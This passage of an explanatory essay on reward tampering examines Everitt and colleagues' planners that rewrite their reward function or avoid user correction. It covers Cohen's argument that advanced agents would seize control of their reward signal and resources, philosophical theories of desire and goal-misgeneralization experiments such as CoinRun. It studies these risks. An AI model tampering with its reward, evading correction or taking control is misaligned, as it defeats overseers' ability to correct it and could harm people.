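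Demski and Garrabrant credit this second design to Daniel Dewey, who also proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that such a planner could learn its scoring function over time. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Dewey objected to ordinary reinforcement learning because maximizing particular rewards can diverge from maximizing what people value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the second design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can change any part of their own code.

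The can-collecting robot that stores a 3-point penalty for a rescue and plans ahead can show the difference. Suppose it could cause the penalty to become 0 immediately and at no cost. Starting from a high battery, with the probabilities and discount rate used earlier, its two best plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Return the robot would receive | Return scored with the present penalty |
|---|---|---|
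| Leave the penalty alone and recharge when low | 5 | 5 |
| Change the penalty to 0 and always search | 5.37 | 4.74 |

A planner that maximizes its expected reward chooses the second plan. A planner that scores the outcomes of both plans with its current penalty chooses the first, because the second leads to more rescues.

A small causal diagram shows where the incentive comes from:

$$A \rightarrow S \rightarrow R, \qquad A \rightarrow F \rightarrow R$$

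*A* is the robot's action, *S* is the resulting state of the office, *F* is the reward function in use after the action, and *R* is the number the planner tries to maximize. Everitt and colleagues use the rule that influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward. For the first planner, *F* lies on such a path. The second planner calculates *R* with the function it held before acting, which removes the arrow from *F* to *R*. Its action may still change *F*, but the change no longer raises *R*.

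In symbols, the first planner maximizes the sum on the left and the second maximizes the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

Θₜ is the reward function at step *t*, and Θₖ is the reward function at step *k*, when the planner chooses. A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. For example, if every state already earned the maximum reward, even the first planner would gain nothing by changing the function.

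Everitt and colleagues also point out that an ordinary Markov decision process does not determine whether an action counts as tampering. In such a model, an office where the penalty is 0 is another state with different rewards. To call the change tampering, someone has to identify part of the environment as the reward function and say what the designer intended. The first planner's preference for the change does not depend on these labels.

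### A planner that avoids correction

The second design can create an incentive to keep the reward function as it is, even if it is wrong. In a simple game that Everitt and colleagues analyze, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so each diamond in the area should earn 1 point per step and each rock should cost 1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. It switches to the intended rewards if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also change the settings itself. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond:

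| Plan | Points received per step | Scored with the present function | Scored as the designer intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the settings and bring in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Make both objects count as positive and bring in all three | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user and bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first planner picks the second row. A planner that scores futures with its present function picks the first row, so it leaves the settings alone but avoids the user. It avoids the user because a corrected function would guide its later actions. In the diagram, this adds a path from *F* through a later action to *S* and then to *R*.

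Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. In their game, the user corrects the agent, which then gathers diamonds. The drawback is that it may push rocks into the goal area and have to remove them later. A designer who mainly wants protection against accidental changes to the reward function might prefer the planner that preserves it.

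A planner also lacks an incentive to change the function only if the function has no other effects. If other people could inspect the function, for example, the planner might want to change it to convince them that the planner would cooperate.

### What the function uses as input

A planner that scores futures with a fixed function can still have an incentive to influence the function's inputs. If the can-collecting robot's function counts the cans in predicted camera images, the diagram contains a path from the robot's action through the images to the score. Influencing the images no longer helps if the function instead counts the cans themselves, as represented in the robot's model of the office.

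Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate form of tampering, with its own solutions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objects that their solution requires designers to supply an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can do for the real world. Cohen considers tampering with the function itself a "phantom" problem for planners that use a model, because a planner given its reward function by the designer doesn't need to model that function as something that could change. In his view, the serious problem concerns information from the outside world.

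Someone also has to supply the function, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies as the main drawback of systems that maximize a function of the world's state. As an alternative, Everitt and colleagues consider treating feedback from people as evidence about a fixed function the planner cannot observe. Misleading evidence would then be useless to the planner, so it would have an incentive to get informative feedback. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, it would visit the user as soon as possible.

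This approach relies on the designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. If those assumptions are wrong, the planner may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. It could also seek information in ways people would object to, such as interrogating them. Demski and Garrabrant add that even a planner that correctly identified its goal as satisfying people's preferences might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

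### A box, a camera and six assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies a planner that has to learn where its reward comes from. In the paper's example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the planner as reward. The example assumes the box is accurate, which sets aside the familiar problem of choosing the wrong measure.

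If the camera has always read the box correctly, two hypotheses fit the planner's past rewards perfectly. The first is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the second is that it equals the number the camera reads. If the two numbers ever differ, the reward will match the camera's reading, because that is what the computer receives, so evidence can refute only the first hypothesis.

In the essay and in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument:

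1. A sufficiently advanced planner forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, a planner with a wide enough range of actions can probably accomplish it.
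6. It can beat less capable opponents in a contest if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead the planner to test the hypotheses and adopt the one about the camera. Its best plan is to keep the camera's number as high as possible for as long as possible. The last two assumptions imply that the planner could do this even if people tried to stop it. More resources could always make its future reward slightly more secure, so Cohen concludes that the planner would take the resources people need to live.

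A numerical example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the planner receives 0.6 per step by improving the world, but could receive 1 per step by controlling the camera's number if the camera hypothesis is true. It assigns that hypothesis a probability of 1%, and it gives up one step's reward to test it. The expected benefit of testing is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining step, so testing makes up for the forgone 0.6 only if more than 150 steps remain. A planner that maximizes only the next five rewards would not run the test. If the camera hypothesis has an initial probability of one in a billion, the test is worthwhile only if more than 1.5 billion steps remain.

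AIXI's weighting shows how such a low probability could arise, since a hypothesis that takes 30 more bits to specify starts out about a billion times less likely. Cohen thinks something like this would happen with a program that had only played chess, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a hypothesis that also describes the Earth, a computer and the part of its memory that records wins. But a system that does economically useful work in the real world probably has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis would add little complexity. Cohen also expects many advanced systems to start from pretrained models of the world.

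Cohen's interviewers asked whether people could tell the planner that certain rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would also reach the planner through some physical signal. A revised hypothesis, that reward equals the camera's number unless that signal arrives, would fit the evidence just as well. Enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the planner to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

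### Which premises come from the convention

The textbook's boundary convention supplies a part of the argument that comes before the six numbered assumptions, namely that reward reaches the RL agent from outside. If the planner also has to learn how its environment works, it must learn about the source of reward. None of the six assumptions follows from where the textbook draws the boundary.

| Premise | Basis | When it could fail |
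|---|---|---|
| Reward comes from outside the RL agent | Boundary convention | The designer gives the planner a fixed function for scoring outcomes |
| The system chooses actions to maximize expected reward | Definition of the idealized planner; empirical for a trained network | The network learned to do tasks without aiming at reward |
| 1. Good hypotheses about reward | Empirical | The system is not capable enough |
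| 2. Rational information-seeking | Empirical, and partly a design choice | The system is pessimistic about unfamiliar plans |
| 3. No strong bias against the camera hypothesis | Empirical | The system knows only a narrow world, such as chess |
| 4. Cheap tests | Empirical | The system cares only about the near future |
| 5. Lasting control over reward is possible | Empirical | The system and its human operator are physically isolated until the task ends |
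| 6. The system would win | Empirical | People remain more capable |

Cohen has designed systems intended to violate the second and fifth assumptions, but doubts that developers will do so by accident. In the essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that, if developers build dangerously capable systems without trying to avoid the six assumptions, every such system will violate at least one of them. Cohen calls this estimate deliberately optimistic.

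The argument starts from a reward that the planner can't set at will, but concludes that the planner would control that reward almost completely. By the textbook's test, the reward calculation would then no longer belong to the environment, and the task would no longer be well posed. The argument is still consistent, because the boundary describes the task at the start and doesn't limit what a machine can later learn to control.

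### Networks that may not aim at reward

The argument applies to systems that choose actions to maximize expected reward. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" to mean anything that optimizes a reward signal, which is more than the formal role requires. AIXI maximizes reward by definition. But as Turner has argued, a network trained with policy gradients need not calculate expected reward, so it does not necessarily have the incentives of an ideal planner.

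Cohen answers that some tasks require a system to pursue reward deliberately. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, a system has to use its early attempts to find out what earns reward, then apply what it has learned. Cohen concludes that any system that earns very high rewards across many settings must be trying to earn them. If the system is a neural network, its internal computation would have to include something like hypothesis testing, even if nobody programmed it in.

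The example shows that a highly capable network must be able to use the score as evidence of what counts as success, but not whether the network would pursue success or the score if the two diverged.

In Cohen's framework, a network that pursues success would have a strong bias against the camera hypothesis, so the third assumption would fail. Cohen says in the interview that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same system. Much of the disagreement with Turner is therefore about how strong a bias training produces, which is an empirical question. Cohen expects a system with such a bias to be generally dogmatic and therefore less capable. But a system could also understand that the camera determines its reward and still not make reward its goal.

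Turner's other evidence is that people learn partly from reward but mostly don't pursue the reward signal in their brains. Cohen replies that people have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they did not learn from reward, so people are weak evidence about systems that learn only from reward. This reply is weaker for language models, because their earlier training on text may also have given them tendencies that did not come from reward.

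The argument also doesn't apply to a system that has stopped learning, because no experiment can then change its model of where reward comes from. Cohen acknowledges this but expects developers to want advanced systems that keep learning. Freezing a language model's weights may not be enough to stop it from learning, since it can still learn from the text in its context, including any scores it receives there.

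## What it would mean for a system to want reward

Cohen and Turner disagree about whether advanced systems will want reward, but "wanting reward" can mean more than one thing. A mouse in a T-shaped maze is a simpler case to start with. It finds cheese at the end of the left arm, and as it eats, neurons deep in its brain release dopamine, a chemical signal that strengthens whatever led to the cheese. After a few days it turns left every time. It may want the dopamine signal, or it may want the cheese. It may also want neither, if the signal has only built a habit of turning left. Nobody can tell which until something in the maze changes:

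| What the mouse is like | The cheese moves to the right arm, in plain view | A lever sets off the signal without cheese, and the mouse knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the signal | Goes right | Presses the lever |
| Wants the cheese | Goes right | Ignores the lever |
| Has only a habit | Goes left | Ignores the lever |

The word "reward" hides the difference between the first two rows. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), rewards are objects, such as the cheese, while in Sutton and Barto's textbook, reward is a number. A mouse that wants cheese therefore wants reward in Schultz's sense but not in Sutton and Barto's. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes a "reward object" in the world from scalar reward signals in the head. In one of Sripada's examples, a fan's reward object is the Detroit Lions, a football team whose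 successes set off the signals.

Philosophers also disagree about what wanting is. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main theories by what they treat as essential to wanting: a tendency to act, a tendency to feel pleasure, or a certain kind of learning.

### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a creature desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. This simple version is too broad, since a person who stutters would count as desiring to stutter. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a better version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which people desire something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true.

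On this view, the mouse that follows the cheese to the right arm probably wants cheese. The mouse that keeps turning left is harder to judge, because it might want cheese but falsely believe that the cheese is still on the left. Only further trials can show whether it has this false belief or doesn't want cheese. An ordinary mouse has no beliefs about dopamine, so it never acts in order to get it.

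Critics say the theory still counts too many states as desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on. Dennis Stampe's example was a tennis player who believes that a certain way of serving will lead to a double fault and, out of nerves, starts to serve that way. Some defenders answer Stampe by requiring that the inner state have the function of producing the action, and the nervous player's belief doesn't have that function.

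### Schroeder's reward theory

Timothy Schroeder developed the learning-based theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and, with Nomy Arpaly, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the theory, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder's argument resembles the discovery that water is H₂O. People knew water by its effects before they knew what it was, and they likewise know desire by its effects on action, feeling and attention. Schroeder holds that the dopamine-releasing reward system in the brain is the common cause of these effects, and that its essential function is to produce a learning signal. He concludes that desires are states of that system.

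According to the theory, the mouse desires cheese because representing itself as eating cheese helps to produce a learning signal. This link between the representation and the signal exists even when the mouse is asleep, much as a light bulb stays wired to its switch when it is off. The mouse desires the cheese because that is what it represents, while the signal is only an output. The mouse would also desire the signal if its brain monitored its own dopamine and a high reading drove further learning, but the theory does not require a brain to work that way.

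On this theory, the man with the radios has no desire if a playing radio triggers no learning signal in him. A creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this will probably seem outlandish. Schroeder can reply that discoveries about what a thing is often seem outlandish.

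It is less clear that the theory always identifies cheese as what the mouse wants. The desire for food comes and goes with appetite, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* points out that Schroeder ends up treating food as a means to something else. On his account, the animal wants, for its own sake, to keep its blood sugar, salt and so on near set levels. The reviewer objects that this is surely not all a hungry child wants when reaching for a roll. Schroeder's account would similarly imply that the mouse wants cheese only as a way to reach a certain blood sugar level. That is a strange account of the mouse, but even if it is right, the mouse does not want dopamine.

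### Before and after the cheese

The learning signal does not stay attached to the cheese. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026, uses a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The mouse learns from the same kind of error as DQN, but for states instead of actions and without discounting:

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the value the mouse assigns to hearing the sound, *V*(*s′*) is the value it assigns to whatever comes after the cheese, and *r* is the reward from the cheese. If both values start at 0 and *r* is 1, then the error δ is 1, and adding it to *V*(*s*) raises the value of the sound to 1. On the next trial the cheese produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs earlier, when the sound begins. In 1992 Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkeys that pressed a lever for apple juice after a light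 blinked. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the juice, and later they responded to the light.

If a mouse desired whatever currently triggers its dopamine, the trained mouse would desire the sound and no longer the cheese. Arpaly and Schroeder avoid this result by tying desire to the reward received, *r*, which is still 1. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) ties it to the reward expected. Pober's main argument is that a desire for cheese must act before the mouse gets any, but the brain registers received reward only afterwards. The original theory also implies that a mouse that has never encountered cheese already desires it, if cheese would trigger the signal. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that the mouse already wanted something more general, such as fatty food.

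They rejected the expected-reward version because an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, while a desire can't be. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow", but differ in how a person should respond when that content doesn't match the world. The person should revise the belief but, if possible, change the weather to satisfy the desire.

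Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, proposes a broader theory in which a creature desires whatever it assigns reward or expected value, at a level below conscious thought. This includes things wanted only as a means to something else. The mouse can want to reach the left arm because the cheese is there, and a person can want to grind coffee beans without caring about grinding.

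### A system in training and a fixed policy

Now let a program control a simulated mouse. Engineers give a reward of 1 whenever it reaches simulated cheese, and later they freeze the program's weights. The theories then give different answers:

| System | Disposition to act | Received reward (Schroeder) | Reward or expected value (Haas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient network, in training | Depends on its behavior | Not by itself, because a separate program supplies the reward | Only if it has come to represent value |
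| The same network, frozen | Same as before | No, because learning has stopped | Same as before |
| DQN, in training | Depends on its behavior | Doubtful, for the same reason | Apparently yes |
| DQN, frozen | Same as before | No | Apparently yes |

On the first theory, freezing an agent's weights doesn't change what it wants, because the agent keeps its dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on Stalnaker's theory, even a simple RL agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. If an agent was trained to find cheese that was always on the left, its goal might be to go left rather than to find cheese.

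On Schroeder's theory, the system in training has a learning signal, but the network's own representations need not produce it. A separate program reads the simulated mouse's position and returns a 1 or a 0. Tan is more generous in *Can machines have desires?*, arguing that actor-critic systems can treat things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. The critic in such a system helps produce the error δ by supplying *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*). But Schroeder's theory depends on *r*, which still comes from elsewhere, so Tan's conclusion fits better with a theory based on expected reward.

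Pausing the training program for an hour might be like putting the mouse to sleep, since the policy would still be linked to learning. But a frozen copy of the policy on a customer's computer has no such link, so Schroeder's theory implies that the copy desires nothing, even if it finds its way around every obstacle to the cheese. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory, while others will say that the copy only behaves as though it had desires.

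Theories that make pleasure essential set a further condition. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin suggests that an evaluation felt as good or bad has to be conscious, concern something present or imagined, motivate a response to it, and feed into further thinking. The part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions might meet the conditions other than consciousness, and it works without any reward signal. DQN's outputs are a weaker candidate, because they come at the end of the evaluation and resemble urges to act. Butlin sees no reason to think that such states require continued training.

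### Outside the RL agent but inside the animal

The textbook puts the reward calculation in the environment, but that calculation can still happen inside the organism whose desires reward is supposed to explain. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) draws one boundary around the organism and another, inside it, around the RL agent. Between them is an "internal environment" containing the critic, which here means the process that produces the primary reward, not the critic of an actor-critic system. The mouse's dopamine system is outside the RL agent but inside the mouse. Singh and colleagues call the usual picture, in which reward arrives from the outside world, seriously misleading about animals.

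They then ask which reward function evolution should build in. Let *F*(*h*) be the reproductive fitness that results from a life history *h*. The best reward function for a learner *A* is the one that gives the highest average fitness over the environments *E* that it might be born into:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A} \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The learner never sees *F*. It learns from *r* alone.

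In the first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and many did better than any that rewarded only the relief of hunger. This was the best:

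| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

When the animal was hungry, being thirsty as well reduced its reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only one included a penalty of this kind, but when the penalty was too large, the animal stayed hydrated and ate too rarely.

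In the second experiment, the food was in boxes, and the animal could eat it only during the single step when a box was half open. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. With this reward function, the animal had already learned to open boxes by the time food appeared.

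On Schroeder's theory, the first animal plausibly desires not to be thirsty, although its fitness is measured only by hunger. The reward function takes the animal's thirst and hunger as input, so these internal states drive its learning. A reward calculation outside the RL agent can therefore ground a desire, as long as it is inside the creature that has the desire. The textbook boundary doesn't show whether the calculation is inside the creature, because it marks only where the RL agent ends.

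A language model's grader is usually outside both lines. The model is like a mouse whose dopamine neurons an experimenter stimulates by remote control whenever a camera shows it touching a lever. The mouse would soon touch the lever often. But the perception that triggers the signal is the experimenter's, so on Schroeder's theory the mouse has no desire to touch the lever for its own sake. On the dispositional view, it might have that desire. One could draw a larger line around the model, the grader and the training program, and that combined system might satisfy Schroeder's theory, but it would not be the system that customers use.

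A reward outside the agent can still cause its desires without being part of them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a model-based learner as an agent with desires plus "a little demon" that manipulates them. On theories that define desire by its function, an outside process can also help make a state a desire. Natural selection happened outside every individual mouse, yet it gave mice states whose function is to get them fed. If training also creates functions, as Butlin argues, a grader could be part of what makes some of a trained model's states desires, and the model would keep those desires after its weights were frozen. It would still be uncertain whether their function was to earn reward or to do whatever had earned it.

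### One number with two jobs

de Font-Reaulx argues that the usual framework asks too much of reward. As a training signal, it has to be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth. As the thing a creature ultimately aims at, it has to account for everything the creature values. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of finding one thing that does both "the puzzle of reward".

Nativists identify reward with signals that evolution attached to a short list of triggers, such as rich food, sex and injury. This account fits the mouse fairly well, but it implies that people pursue science and love as roundabout ways of setting off those signals. If the signal itself is the goal, the best possible life is also one spent pressing a button that produces it. Yet people see such behavior, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can sometimes resist it.

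The objection about the button applies only if the creature aims at the signal. Schroeder's mouse aims at cheese. The planner discussed by Everitt and colleagues scores futures with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by forcing the signal up. The objection about science and love is harder to avoid, because it is about how short the list is.

On the goal-based view, reward is progress toward goals that a creature has acquired. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield start from the fact that nature supplies sensations, such as the taste of an apple, but not reward values, so an animal has to work out the value for itself. They suggest that people develop goals, such as getting married, that work like the body's set points, and that reward comes from measuring the distance to them. This could help explain why the same outcome can please or disappoint. In *Intrinsic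 rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe how the value people experience from an outcome depends on what else they could have had.

De Font-Reaulx raises two problems for this view. First, acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, but learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide. Second, the wish to prove a famous mathematical conjecture works very differently from the taste of sugar, so it is unclear how both could be the same simple signal. A defender could answer the first problem by saying that the earliest goals are innate, but the view would then be partly nativist.

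### Reward signals as evidence

In de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the creature aims at a hidden quantity called "basic value", and the reward signal is evidence about that quantity. Similarly, the brain uses signals from the retina to judge distance, but it is not trying to see those signals. When the mouse eats cheese, the dopamine is evidence that eating cheese is valuable. If the mouse knows that an electrode caused the dopamine, it can discount the signal as a person discounts an optical illusion. Other evidence counts too, so someone who reads that a donut has 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite.

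In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function *r* does both jobs. De Font-Reaulx adds a hidden parameter θ, which fixes the basic value *u*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) of taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s′*. The learner never observes the true parameter, θ\*. After each step it receives an observation *o*, whose probability depends on θ, and it updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

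$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\, b_t(\theta)$$

Its estimate of a state's value is the average over the possible parameters, weighted by how probable it considers each one.

Suppose eating cheese has a basic value of either 1 or 0, and the mouse initially considers each equally likely. A dopamine signal follows the cheese 80% of the time if its value is 1, and 20% of the time if its value is 0. The mouse should be 80% confident that the value is 1 after one signal, and 94% confident after two. A signal from the electrode is equally likely whether the value is 1 or 0, so a mouse that knows the electrode caused the signal should not change its estimate.

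De Font-Reaulx says that the estimates converge on the true values if the learner's model is correctly specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. The mouse need not use Bayes' rule. It can put the observation where the reward used to be in the ordinary learning rule:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,o + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

This also converges if the signal is right on average at each step,

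$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

and if the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. The standard proof also requires it to keep visiting every state while its learning rate α shrinks in a suitable way. (For a fixed way of behaving, the rule learns the values of that behavior. Finding the best behavior takes a related rule such as Q-learning.) Random noise does no lasting harm. A signal that is 0 half the time and 2 the other half teaches the same values as one that is always 1. A steady bias is different. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the mouse will go on overvaluing sweet food however long it learns.

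The mouse's signals would be the same if basic value were sweetness, so something other than the signals has to make health its target. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. A person could organize their life around holiness even if holiness did not exist. But the convergence result assumes a true parameter θ\* to converge on, and if nothing corresponds to holiness, that person's estimates have no correct values to approach.

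Sripada holds that a reward function can't be learned, because it sets the standard by which learning succeeds or fails. If an agent's reward function favors cheese over grapes, no amount of value learning will lead it to favor grapes. The evidentialist mouse, however, could come to prefer grapes if it found out that its signals had made cheese seem more valuable than it was. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because the evidentialist's target is also fixed and the mouse has to start with some assumptions about how signals relate to value.

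De Font-Reaulx's lesson for AI safety is that a rational agent of this kind would not force up its own reward signal. Like the planner that treats people's feedback as evidence, it gains nothing from misleading signals. But training is not guaranteed to produce such an agent. The learning rule above has the same form whether *o* is the target or only evidence about it, so an engineer can't tell from the rule in the training code whether a system wants *o* itself. The system's behavior when it knows a signal is fake is more informative.

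## Testing whether trained models pursue reward or other goals

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, reversing the usual search for a policy given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so the set always includes this useless one. Under that function, it would be optimal for the can-collecting robot to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, but driving in circles would be optimal too.

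Watching a system in more situations can narrow the set, provided the system always chooses the best action for whatever it wants. Animals and trained networks don't always do this, so an observer has to work out both what the system wants and how it turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the second unknown as a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy:

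$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every state, so further observation of its behavior can't help. At least four pairs fit the can-collecting robot's policy of searching when high and recharging when low:

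| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cans count for, rescues count against | Looks ahead and picks the best action |
| Cans count against, rescues count for | Looks ahead and picks the worst action |
| 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Zero everywhere | Follows this policy regardless of reward |

Most people would choose the first row, but simplicity does not justify that choice. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the last two rows contain little else, so they are among the shortest. The second row adds only two minus signs to the first. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann make this part of the argument only for "reasonable" languages.

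They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the theorem applies to any policy. They conclude that an observer needs some assumption about goals or planners that behavior alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time, as when spectators see a chess player leave the queen unprotected and assume it was a mistake rather than a wish to lose. Researchers who test AI systems similarly assume that a system is fairly competent and isn't trying to fail. They then compare a short list of goals that would have led to the same behavior in training, and look for a situation where those goals would lead to different behavior.

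### A coin at the end of the level

An early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged enemies competently and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

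An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To test whether the network was heading for the wall rather than simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. In Kenton and colleagues' detailed diagram of an actor-critic system, the actor's goal is a high estimate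 from the critic. Here the network was the actor, and it moved away from the place its critic rated highest, so even that goal did not carry over to the new levels.

Two further experiments tested which goals a network had learned. In one, the network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed color more than shape. In the other, a network earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. In testing, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could no longer help it earn reward.

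More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the network much better at seeking it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), networks trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. A designer can use this remedy only after noticing which goals coincide in training.

The coin experiment shows that a system trained on a reward does not necessarily pursue either that reward or the object that earned it. The experiment leaves open whether the network's goal should be described as moving right or as getting points, which it had only ever found on the right. Cohen treated two such descriptions of a chess program as equivalent, and there may be no difference between them for a small game-playing network.

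### Scores for goal-directedness

To say that the CoinRun network pursues the wrong goal, one has to distinguish it from a network that simply fails. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world by comparing two explanations of a path τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over goals *R* that the path might serve, and the second averages over fixed rules *d* that might have produced it without any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A policy that reliably went to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized a route, and moved randomly once its starting point changed, had a probability of about 7%. For systems much larger than a grid world, sensible weights are hard to choose,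 and the sums quickly become too long to compute.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. They ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision *D* among *n* options in situation *S*, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

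*U* is the goal, expressed as a utility function, and π is the system's actual policy. The prediction π′ can assume any level of success at *U*, but is otherwise as random as possible. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would one that always fled from it, because the score measures how much the goal helps predict the mouse's behavior, not whether the mouse succeeds.

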